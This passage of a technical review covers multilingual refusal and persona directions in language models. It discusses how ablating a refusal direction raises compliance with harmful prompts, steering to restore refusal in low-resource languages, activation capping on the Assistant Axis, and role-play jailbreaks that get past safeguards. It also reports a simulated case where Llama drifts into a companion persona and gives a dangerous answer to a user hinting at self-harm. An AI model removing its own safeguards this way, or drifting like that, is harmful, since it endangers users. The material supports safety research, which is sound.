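averaged over all prompts. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 when they overlap. The table sets the scores beside the compliance rates without any intervention.

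| Language | Llama-3.1-8B compliance | Llama silhouette | Qwen2.5-7B compliance | Qwen silhouette | Gemma-2-9B compliance | Gemma silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Korean | 29.2% | 0.25 | 23.4% | 0.22 | 7.9% | 0.29 |
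| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in all three models, as the account predicts, but the other languages fit poorly. In Llama, their order is nearly the reverse of what the account predicts. German, the safest of them, has the lowest score, and Korean and Yoruba, the least safe, have the highest. Yoruba also has the second-highest score in Qwen. It has the lowest score only in Gemma, where German and Korean score nearly the same even though the model answers more than five times as many harmful requests in Korean.

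Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's high scores to the tight clustering of its harmful prompts, which raises the score even when the two groups are close together. The anomaly may also depend on the model, since Ivanova found 0.085 for Yoruba compared with 0.356 for English in the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

The silhouette score also has a more general problem. Distances in the whole activation space reflect every difference between prompts, including topic and length, and this unrelated variation pulls the score towards zero. Suppose prompts vary independently along 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the harmful and harmless averages differ by 6 along only one direction. Two prompts from the same group are then about 14.1 apart and two from different groups about 15.4, which gives a silhouette score of only 0.08. Yet a probe that reads only that direction, with its threshold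 halfway between the averages, would misclassify about one prompt in 700. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A model can also be unsafe despite a high score, because both groups can lie below the refusal threshold.

A further experiment by Wang and colleagues gives more direct evidence that position matters. In six languages, they took the average difference between the harmful prompts a model had answered and those it had refused. Subtracting this difference from the answered prompts made the models refuse at least 75% of them, and adding it to the refused prompts made the models answer between 20% and 100% of them. However, some of the averages rest on very little data. Gemma answered only eight of the German test prompts (1.4%). The experiment also did not include a comparison vector of the same size.

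Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that weak separation does not fully explain these failures. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and built one harmfulness direction from the ten languages with the largest share of web text. Scores along this direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, including several where the models seldom refused. However, harmful prompts scored lower in the languages with the least web text, which is the slide in the bell-curve model measured in real activations.

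The evidence is clearest for languages that PolyRefuse originally left out, so it doesn't settle the case of Korean. An AUROC of 0.85 also leaves some overlap, which probably adds to the problem in some languages. Still, the shift explains how a model can lose most of its refusals in a language even when harmful and harmless prompts remain separated, which the silhouette scores can't explain.

### How far "universal" reaches

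The full claim is that the refusal direction is universal across safety-aligned languages. The claim is substantive even with that qualification, because a model could refuse reliably in Thai through a separate mechanism, and removing a German direction would then have left refusal in Thai intact. But the qualification excludes the languages where a safety team has most reason to worry, and later tests on Belarusian, Bashkir, Tajik and several African languages gave much more mixed results.

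The fourteen languages cover seven families and seven writing systems, which is a strength. But eight of them are Indo-European, and Yoruba is the only one that Ivanova considers clearly low-resource. Hindi and Portuguese, two of the most widely spoken languages, are missing.

Machine translation is another limit. Wang and colleagues checked it by translating prompts back into English and comparing their meaning with the originals. On a scale where 100 is identical, Dutch scored 91, Thai 82 and Yoruba 72. This check can miss awkward wording, because the second translation may correct errors in the first. In one published example, an English command became a dangling infinitive phrase in German ("to start a campaign ..."). Translation could also make the directions look more alike than they are. The harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic and style as well as harm, and translation carries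 those differences into every language. Prompts written by native speakers would show how much of the similarity remains without those shared differences.

However, poor translation probably isn't the main reason safety differs between languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which also used prompts translated from English, reports that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in its measure of how language affects safety. English was the least safe language in 22 of the model configurations it covered, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that translated prompts avoid refusal because they look unfamiliar.

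PolyRefuse consists of direct requests, and gaps in refusal rates between languages can reverse when the request is wrapped in a role-play story. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that refusal rates on such prompts were higher in Bengali than in English, by 28 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 41 for Qwen2.5-7B. Replies that weren't refusals were also less harmful outside English, apparently because the models followed the long stories less competently. A low compliance rate on such prompts could therefore reflect poor comprehension more than good safety.

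The experiments concern refusal rather than recognition of harm. Wang and colleagues took their directions from the tokens after the user's instruction, and they describe their analysis as downstream of harm recognition. Zhao and colleagues separated the directions for harmfulness and refusal, and found that retraining a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of harmfulness. A model can evidently still recognise harm after it stops refusing, so poor refusal in a language does not prove that the model misses the harm.

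Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, traced harm recognition and refusal separately in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In a middle layer, the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts pointed in similar directions across languages, with a cosine of about 0.90 between English and each of Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The signal was weaker in the Indian languages, where the difference had a length of 22 to 25, compared with 37.4 in English. The change in activations that accompanied an actual refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer.

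Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many specialised sub-networks, called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with harm. In the middle layer, English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language, but in the last layer it shared two at most. This evidence is only correlational, but it suggests that the model detects harm using parts of the network that the languages share, then produces refusals through increasingly separate parts.

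The shared stage can still trigger the separate ones. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at every generation step, the model refused 65% of the harmful Indian-language requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. Unlike the addition test on PolyRefuse, this test included harmless requests, so it shows that adding a shared direction can restore refusal selectively, at least in this model and at a strength chosen for these languages.

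## Refusal in languages with little training data

Most of the languages in which models refuse least were not among the original fourteen. Aziz and colleagues grouped their 23 languages by share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and averaged the results of three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B). The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with a share above 1%, 78.9% in those with 0.1% to 1%, and only 43.9% in the six below 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Results from 2026 conflict sharply on whether an English refusal direction is of any use in such languages, partly because the studies measured it differently.

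### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova repeated Wang and colleagues' procedure on Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, three new languages chosen because a reader of Russian, Turkish and Farsi could check the machine translations at least roughly, though the check was weakest for Bashkir. Without any intervention, the model answered 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The number of speakers doesn't explain this order, since Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian (8.4 million against 5.1 million). The model probably answered fewer harmful prompts in Belarusian because the language is close to Russian.

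With these starting points, removing a refusal direction can raise compliance by up to 75 percentage points in Belarusian but by only 8 in Tajik, a ceiling effect that Ivanova's score Δ corrects for. When Ivanova removed the English direction, Belarusian compliance rose from 0.247 to 0.998, so

Δ = (0.998 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 0.751 / 0.753 ≈ 1.00

In Tajik, the compliance rate rose from 0.920 to 0.991. The model had refused few prompts to begin with, and the English direction removed most of those refusals (Δ = 0.89). The table gives Δ for every pair and the approximate number of the 572 test prompts that the model refused beforehand.

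| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.26 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| *Refused beforehand* | *544* | *431* | *69* | *46* |

The English direction carried over to all three languages. The Belarusian direction carried over to English and, less completely, to Tajik. Its result of 0.13 in Bashkir amounts to about nine prompts, which is within the margin of error.

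Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language. That is fair for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.25 to 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.76) and in English from 0.05 to 0.33. These are large effects, though a comparison with random directions is needed to show how much of them is specific to refusal. Removing the Tajik direction had no net effect on Tajik itself, where only 46 refusals remained, but removing the English direction eliminated most of those.

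The −1.30 is stranger because removing the Bashkir direction from Bashkir prompts more than doubled the number of refusals, from about 69 to 159. This could happen if the direction was poorly chosen, since setting such a direction to zero can move prompts towards refusal, as with language C in the invented example. The intervention may also have garbled some replies, causing the classifier to label them as refusals.

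Ivanova also added the English direction to the model's activations. Compliance with harmful prompts fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian, from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. Ivanova interprets the higher remaining compliance in Bashkir and Tajik as a sign that the English direction has limited power where a language's representations match English poorly. But the drop in those two languages was about twice as large as in Belarusian. In the bell-curve model used above for Yoruba, the shift is about 1.6 standard deviations in Belarusian, 1.4 in Bashkir and 1.6 in Tajik. The direction may therefore have worked about equally well in all three, with Bashkir and Tajik starting further from refusal. If so, a larger shift might bring compliance in those languages close to zero, but it would also move harmless prompts closer to refusal, and Ivanova's figures don't cover harmless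 prompts.

### Why the Bashkir and Tajik directions are poor

A shortage of examples is one possible cause, because the procedure uses only harmful prompts that the model is inclined to refuse. PolyRefuse has 260 harmful training prompts per language. If the model refused these at the same rates as the test prompts, about 196 would remain in Belarusian, 31 in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik.

An average over 21 prompts is noisy, but the silhouette scores allow a rough estimate of how noisy. Let V be the average squared distance of a prompt from the centre of its group, g the distance between the harmful and harmless centres, and n the number of refused prompts. Two prompts from the same group are then about √(2V) apart and two from different groups about √(2V + g²), so a silhouette score s implies

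g² / 2V = 1/(1 − s)² − 1

The sampling error in the harmful average has a squared length of about V/n, and nearly all of it lies at right angles to the true difference. Ignoring the smaller error in the harmless average, the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is therefore about

1 / √(1 + V/(n g²))

Ivanova's silhouette scores are 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir, and both languages come out at about 0.93. With only 10 refused prompts, Tajik would still reach 0.86. Noise of this kind can't explain why the Bashkir direction is almost perpendicular to the English one (cosine −0.01). Joad and colleagues estimated their directions from just 32 prompts per class, and those directions could still steer the model.

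The estimate treats the refused prompts as a random sample of the harmful ones, which they almost certainly aren't. If the 21 prompts that Qwen refuses in Tajik share a topic, or contain words it learned from Russian, the difference in means will reflect the topic or the words as well as refusal. Collecting more prompts through the same filter wouldn't remove this bias.

The best layer also varies by language. Ivanova uses layer 30 as the reference point for English and Belarusian, but the Bashkir signal aligned best with the others at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25. A team that chooses a layer using only English could therefore miss a usable direction for another language at a different layer.

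Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. One would build an English direction from only 21 refused prompts to measure the effect of scarcity alone. The other would build a Tajik direction from all harmful prompts, refused or not, to measure the effect of the filter, though that direction would represent harmfulness more than refusal.

Aziz and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the second one in their six low-resource languages, using directions to classify prompts. With only a few labelled examples, a direction pooled from ten well-resourced languages usually did better than one built in the target language, provided they used the same examples to reset the pooled direction's threshold. One or two examples of each kind were often enough to improve on the old threshold. For a safety team with little data, recalibrating a direction from other languages is evidently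 more likely to work well than building a new one.

### How much of the English signal African languages keep

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Instead of intervening, Oppong and colleagues asked how far the harmless-to-harmful step in each language points along the English one. Their measure, the retained component, is

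retained component = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

where r_en and r_ℓ are the differences in means for English and for language ℓ. It equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of the two lengths, so a language scores low if its step points elsewhere or is short. In the invented example, language B retains 50% and language C 25%.

The harmful prompts come from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each prompt to make a literal version, then rewrote it as people in their community would naturally phrase it. Each cell below gives the layer 16 value for the literal version first, then the value for the culturally adapted one.

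| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7%, 2.4% | 5.8%, 4.9% | 8.6%, 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6%, −2.9% | −1.6%, −3.7% | 1.0%, −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1%, 1.9% | −7.4%, −7.6% | −1.2%, 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4%, −7.7% | 27.3%, 27.7% | −1.1%, −2.3% |

Apart from Swahili in Llama, every value is below 10%, and many are negative. Most of the loss comes from the difference in direction. The Swahili step in Llama and the Twi step in Qwen are both about 0.6 times as long as the English step in the same model, but their cosine similarities with it are 0.46 and 0.14, respectively.

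Adapting the prompts culturally made little difference. Within each language, the steps for literally translated and adapted prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996. But some of the adaptations were small. One Swahili pair about a fake bank account differs only in the word for "fake". Both steps also start from the same average of safe prompts, which makes them more alike whatever the harmful prompts contain. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models handle culturally specific harms the same way as translated ones.

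The study's English probe was nearly perfect on English prompts but often gave harmful Hausa and Twi prompts a low probability of being unsafe. Harmful Swahili prompts scored higher in Llama, as expected from the retained component, but they also scored high in Mistral, where that component is negative. The published curves cover only harmful prompts, so the high Swahili scores could mean either that the probe detects harm or that it rates everything in Swahili as unsafe.

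To connect the geometry with behaviour, the study added up the probability of a set of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" and its Swahili counterpart "Samahani". The total averaged about 1%, but a model can refuse in many other ways. Llama's published replies to the fake-account prompts begin with the Swahili for "I am not able", and native speakers judged its Swahili refusals comparatively good. Qwen answered a Twi prompt in French, saying that the question seemed to be in Wolof. The true refusal rate is probably higher than 1%, but the study does not show by how much.

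### Why the results conflict

Removing or adding the English direction shows whether later layers still use it when the prompt is in Tajik, while the retained component shows whether harmful prompts in a language shift the model's activations along that direction. Adding the direction can strongly affect a model even if harmful prompts barely shift its activations that way. Bashkir fits this pattern because the English direction controls refusal there, but the direction built from Bashkir prompts is at right angles to it.

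The studies also used different models, layers and tokens. Ivanova used layer 30 and the fourth-from-last token in a 14-billion-parameter model, while Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 and the final token in smaller models.

These differences still don't account for everything, because Aziz and colleagues also tested Swahili and Amharic in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and their pooled direction worked well above chance in every language. If readings form bell curves of equal width,

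AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.85, which most of their languages exceeded, requires a gap of about 1.5. For a language that retains 10% of the English gap to reach it, the English groups would have to be 15 standard deviations apart. A negative retained component, as for Amharic in Llama, implies an AUROC below 0.5. The two sets of results can't both describe the same direction and the same contrast between prompts.

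In Llama, the two studies use different layers (10 and 16), which might explain their different results. In Qwen, the layers are almost the same (15 and 16), and both studies use the final token. The remaining differences are the pooled direction and the prompts, and the prompts look like the bigger problem. Oppong and colleagues took their safe prompts from a different source for almost every language: a prompt-safety dataset for English, a collection of parallel English and Twi text for Twi, and general instruction datasets for the others. The Twi vector from safe to harmful prompts therefore also reflects a change in the kind of text. If that change has a large effect, the vector can point in a different direction from the English one even when the model represents harm in the same way in both languages.

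PolyRefuse has the opposite weakness, because its shared translations can make the steps look too much alike. The true similarity probably lies between the two results. Translating one set of safe prompts into all four African languages and recomputing the retained component would take little work and would show how much of the loss is real.

### Steering as a remedy

If the English direction works in a language where the model rarely uses it, adding it should make the model safer there without any retraining. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tried this in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala (a Nigerian language with over two million speakers), Hausa, Swahili and Arabic. The method builds a direction v of length one from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts, and then applies

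h′ = h + max(0, α − h · v) v

The formula raises any activation's value along the direction to α if it is below α, and leaves higher values unchanged. It applies to both harmful and harmless prompts, so if both start below α, they end at the same value and the direction no longer distinguishes them. Any selectivity must then come from other differences between the prompts.

The Qwen2.5-7B results at the highest strength, α = 70, show how much this matters. The "after" figures for harmful prompts combine Faruna's baseline with the reported gain.

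| Language | Harmful refused before | Harmful refused after | Harmless refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% |
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% |

Igala and Igbo show a real improvement. Hausa has the largest gain for this model, at 51 points, but the steered model refuses harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones, so it has mostly become less useful. In Llama-3-8B, the same method made the model refuse 96% to 100% of harmless prompts in every language. Mistral-7B did best, gaining 75 points in Igala with 6% false refusals. In Yoruba, it gained only 25 points, with 8% false refusals.

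Faruna's largest gains, 96 to 100 points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa, came from Llama-3.1-70B, but there are no false-refusal figures for that model. Its output probabilities shifted by 3.53 nats for Yoruba and 2.58 for Igala. Both shifts exceed the study's own limit of 2.5, so they don't support Faruna's inference that the shift was small and the model kept its abilities. A variant for Llama-3-8B that steers with a single sparse autoencoder feature disturbed the output much less and gained 70 points in Igbo, but Faruna didn't measure its false refusals either.

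The evidence on lost ability is also thin, because the reported MMLU losses are for smaller values of α than the safety gains. Mistral lost about one percentage point at α = 2, but its safety gains came at α = 25. Qwen lost 0.35 points at α = 40, but its largest gains came at α = 70. Some of the Llama-3-8B figures also can't be right, because a baseline refusal rate of 30% in Igbo plus a gain of 80 points makes 110%.

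Results for Arabic got worse in most of these tests, and Faruna concludes that Arabic safety representations lie in a different region from English ones. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues, who found that removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in every language they tested, including Arabic. Faruna steered Qwen at layer 26 of 28, leaving few layers to turn the change into a refusal, so the settings may have contributed to the result as much as the language did.

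Aziz and colleagues' method first classifies each prompt as harmful or harmless, using readings along ten directions derived from well-resourced languages. It then adds the pooled harmfulness direction for prompts classified as harmful and removes it for the rest. The strength of the intervention is the distance from the lower quartile of harmless readings to the upper quartile of harmful ones, also taken from well-resourced languages.

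| Six low-resource languages, three models | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.8% |
| Classifier set on well-resourced languages only | 54.5% | 10.1% |
| With 32 harmful and 32 harmless target-language examples | 67.2% | 12.7% |

On average, this is a better tradeoff than steering every prompt, but it made Llama less safe in Khmer. With the classifier's threshold set on well-resourced languages, Llama's refusals of harmful Khmer prompts fell from 44.8% to 25.3%. The misplaced threshold sent harmful prompts to the branch that removes the harmfulness direction, which suppressed refusals that the model would otherwise have made. Adding the 64 Khmer examples raised the rate to 58.2%, which suggests that in Llama, at least, the direction carried over to Khmer even though the threshold did not.

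Harmful requests still got through for different reasons in the two models. The classifier missed 94% of these requests in Gemma and 32% in Qwen, which answered the other 68% even after the method added the direction. Better calibration would therefore fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but fewer than a third of Qwen's.

Aziz and colleagues report that steering did not reduce accuracy on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. But the models scored between 23% and 35% in the four languages tested, and guessing among four answers gives 25%, so most of these scores had almost no room to fall. A test of simpler abilities, such as following an everyday instruction in Amharic, would better measure how much steering harms performance.

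### When a failure to help looks like a refusal

All of these figures depend on what counts as a refusal. Qwen2.5-7B refused 26% of harmful Yoruba prompts according to Wang and colleagues, 43.5% according to Aziz and colleagues, and 1% according to Faruna. Faruna used different prompts, but the other two studies used PolyRefuse and differed mainly in how they judged the replies. Aziz and colleagues also found that Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba prompts before any steering. Since this is nearly the same as its refusal rate for harmful prompts, the refusals probably reflect difficulty with Yoruba more than recognition of harm.

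*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem across ten African languages, with models often failing to help with an unsafe request because they lack the language skills rather than because they refuse. Faruna checked 128 steered outputs by hand and found that most apparent refusals from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were statements that the model didn't understand the language. At 70 billion parameters, 92% of the flagged Yoruba refusals and 84% of the Igala ones were genuine. Some of the safety that steering adds to small models is therefore reduced competence, and it could disappear once a later version learns the language better.

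Training on several languages is the main alternative to steering. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) trained models to refuse in 12 European languages. English examples alone did not make the models safe in the other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Multilingual examples could improve safety without lowering Global MMLU scores, but such examples are scarce for Twi or Bashkir. Teaching a model a new language can also weaken its existing safeguards, even when all the training text is harmless, according to evidence cited in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026).

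## Persona directions across languages

A model can also fail by slipping out of its usual character, even if it doesn't answer an obviously harmful request. In a simulated conversation described by the AI company Anthropic, Llama 3.3 70B gradually became a distressed user's romantic companion, then gave a dangerous answer when the user hinted at self-harm. Researchers can track such changes with the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates a model's default assistant state from states in which it plays other characters. They first built it from English text, and later work shows that the direction and the safe range along it change with the language.

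### Building the axis and capping it

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, began with 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. For each role they wrote five instructions telling the model to play it, and combined them with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. Another model judged whether each response was fully in character. Averaging the activations over the tokens of the responses that passed gave one vector per role. The same questions, asked with a neutral instruction or none, gave the default state. The axis is another difference in means:

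v = mean of h in the default state − mean of the role vectors

Roles such as consultant and analyst lie near the assistant end of the axis, and roles such as ghost and bard lie near the other end. As a check, Lu and colleagues computed the direction along which the role vectors vary most, without using the default state. At the middle layer, the cosine between this direction and the axis was above 0.71 in all three models they tested (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

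The axis measures distance from the assistant persona, which is only loosely related to harm. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the model answers harmful requests more often as a demon. In Qwen, the first reply's position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the model then gave harmful answers.

Activation capping stops the model from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis. Despite its name, it sets a minimum and raises any reading that falls below it, using the same formula as Faruna's method for refusal. Lu and colleagues applied it at eight neighbouring layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama. On prompts that use role-play to extract harmful answers, it cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's own summary puts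 the reduction at roughly 50%.

The threshold was the 25th percentile of readings in a large set of default and role-played responses. Lu and colleagues report that the average assistant response lies near this value, which is surprisingly low for a state at one extreme of the axis. If so, the average English response has little margin above the threshold, and in a language with even slightly lower readings, the average response will fall below it.

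### The same axis in 31 languages

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the procedure in Qwen3-32B for English and 30 other languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, translated the prompts. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between each language's axis and the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743.

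The table groups the languages by their share of Common Crawl. The second row of cosines is for a persona vector, which is the difference between the mean activations for responses that show a character and those for responses that don't. Here, the two sets of responses come from the assistant and from five roles at the far end of the axis.

| | High-resource (above 1%) | Medium-resource (0.1% to 1%) | Low-resource (below 0.1%) |
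|---|---|---|---|
| Languages besides English | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Mean cosine with the English axis | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.577 |
| Mean cosine with English, persona-vector method | 0.918 | 0.860 | 0.713 |
| Role-play responses fully in character | 82.4% | 68.4% | 37.9% |

Both methods give the same order, but the persona vectors are much more similar across languages. The cosine therefore depends partly on which roles represent "not the assistant". *Many Are My Names* (2026), a sparse-autoencoder study of personas, builds a similar axis and treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the model's one true assistant direction. It seems wise to treat the axis here the same way.

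Languages with a smaller share of web text also have shorter axes, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean exactly the same order). The default and role-playing states therefore tend to be closer together in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. The general trends recur in the other two models, though the link between web share and cosine is weaker in Llama (0.48, compared with 0.77 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma).

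The axes still share recognisable content. Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a direction makes the model more likely to produce. In 30 of the 31 languages, all except Chinese, the first word vector it selected was one of five English nouns, usually "recommendations" or "policies".

Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model learns a somewhat different assistant persona from the text in each language, and that later training may add to the difference. Lu and colleagues offer some support for the first claim. In Gemma, the main directions of persona variation were nearly identical before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the model probably learned much of this structure from the text it was first trained on. Neither group had access to the training data needed to test the explanation.

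### How much of the gap is error

A low cosine between two axes might just reflect noise, since two measurements of the same axis never agree perfectly. Yoo and colleagues therefore ran the extraction twice in English and twice in Swahili. The cosine between the two runs was 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili.

These figures allow a calculation that the paper does not make. Suppose each measured axis equals the true one plus random error at right angles to it, independent from run to run. If a measured axis has a cosine of c with the true one, two measurements will have a cosine of c² with each other. That makes c about 0.984 for English and 0.941 for Swahili. If the two languages shared one true axis, their measured axes should have a cosine of about

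√(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.93

The observed value is 0.378. Dividing it by 0.93 to correct for noise raises it only to about 0.41, so noise accounts for very little of the gap.

Errors common to both runs are harder to rule out. No native speaker checked the translations, and the judge may have been less reliable in Swahili than in English. The judge also accepted fewer than half as many role-play responses in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. When Yoo and colleagues used every response, not just the accepted ones, the correlation between web share and cosine stayed at 0.774, so the unequal numbers don't explain the trend.

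How the model splits text into tokens may matter more. The tokenizer cuts languages with little training text into more and shorter pieces, and an average over word fragments might give a weaker or different direction. The number of tokens per character had a stronger rank correlation with the cosine (−0.875) than web share did. In a regression with both, each kept a significant effect of similar size (−0.43 and 0.49). With only 30 languages, and with both measures depending on how common a language is, these results don't show that the whole difference comes from the persona itself. Similarity of vocabulary to English had no significant effect once web share was in the regression.

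### A floor that is too high everywhere else

To see whether the English cap would work in other languages, Yoo and colleagues projected each language's average default state onto the English axis at the eight layers that Lu and colleagues had capped. English was above the English threshold and the other 30 languages were all below it. Languages with the least web text tended to be furthest below.

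The cap is meant to act only when the model drifts, but in these languages it would change the average ordinary reply even without drift. Worse, as with Faruna's method, default and role-playing states below the floor would end up at the same reading. Yoo and colleagues did not run capping in other languages, so the effect on replies is unknown, and it might make some of them safer. But Lu and colleagues chose the threshold by weighing safety against ability in English, and there is no reason to expect the same balance in Tamil.

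A low reading may mean that the model really is less assistant-like in that language, or that the language shifts every reading by a fixed amount, as in language B of the invented example. Yoo and colleagues favour the first interpretation. They argue that the model's default state in a low-resource language is already closer to the role-playing end, so a smaller push should be enough to take it out of character.

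They tested this on harmful answers to a role-play jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards by assigning it a character. For each language, they measured how far those answers lay from the default state along the English axis, as a share of the typical length of an activation. The distance averaged 0.080 in high-resource languages, 0.072 in medium-resource languages and 0.057 in low-resource languages. This fits their account, but each average covers only two or three languages, and the confidence intervals for the high-resource and low-resource groups overlap.

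The result is also consistent with a fixed shift combined with a narrower gap between the assistant and the contrasting roles. In the persona-vector version, this gap averaged 17.5 units in high-resource languages and 8.9 in low-resource ones. If the model moves less when it takes on a role, the gap would be smaller wherever its default state lies. Comparing each language's default and role-playing averages on the English axis would distinguish the two explanations.

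If the problem is only a shift, the team can keep the English direction and compute a new threshold from ordinary replies in each language. If the gap between ordinary replies and role-play is also narrower, the new threshold would still not affect ordinary replies, but there would be less room to catch role-play before it is complete.

### Steering with the English axis or a local one

Steering adds the same amount along a direction whatever the activations' starting values, so it tests the direction alone better than capping does. Yoo and colleagues tested steering in nine languages (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), with 315 harmful requests in each. The same role-play jailbreak preceded every request, and they translated it too because the model often answered in English when the jailbreak was in English. They scaled the steering strength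 to the typical size of activations in each language, so the experiment doesn't show whether a strength fixed in English would carry over.

A judge model counted the responses that gave clear, useful help with the harmful request. Without steering, 51.1% of responses overall did so. Steering strongly towards the assistant lowered the share to 22.9%, and steering away from it raised the share to 57.7%.

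The choice of axis made little difference in percentage points. Averaged over pushes away from the assistant, a language's own axis raised harmful assistance by 2.1 points more than the English axis. For pushes towards the assistant, the own-language axis reduced harm slightly more at every strength, but the difference was significant only at the weakest (1.8 points). With a strong push, both axes reduced harm about equally.

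When steering away from the assistant, the two points added by the local axis matter more than they seem to, because they make up roughly a third of the total 6.6-point rise. However, steering towards the assistant is more useful to a safety team, and there the English axis captured nearly all of a 28-point improvement.

### How different directions can steer alike

The English and Swahili axes have a cosine of 0.378, so steering along the English axis would deliver only about 38% of the intended push in Swahili if the later layers responded only to the Swahili axis. They may instead respond mainly to a component that all the axes share, with the rest of each axis having little effect on behaviour.

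Suppose that component points along s, and that the remaining parts of the English and Swahili axes are unrelated. Then

cos(English, Swahili) = cos(English, s) × cos(Swahili, s)

If the later layers used only the shared direction s, equal pushes along two axes that each had a cosine of 0.61 with s would have the same effect, even though the axes' cosine with each other would be about 0.378. If the English axis had a cosine of 0.8 with s and the Swahili axis 0.47, the English axis would even work better in Swahili than the Swahili axis. The small advantage of local axes in the experiment suggests that the later layers also use some of the language-specific part. Averages over nine languages could also hide a larger advantage in one or two of them.

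For other behaviours too, the cosine similarity between directions is only loosely linked to their effect. *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that call external tools, built a direction in each of five languages and tested it in the other four. In Qwen, the directions raised the target behaviour by 64 percentage points in other languages and 59 in their own. In Llama, they raised it by 14 points in other languages and 24 in their own. Ministral's directions were the most closely aligned, with a mean cosine of 0.90, but had the smallest effects, partly because only weak steering was acceptable. Cosine was more informative within a model, since transfer was strongest between Portuguese and Spanish, whose directions were the most similar in all three models.

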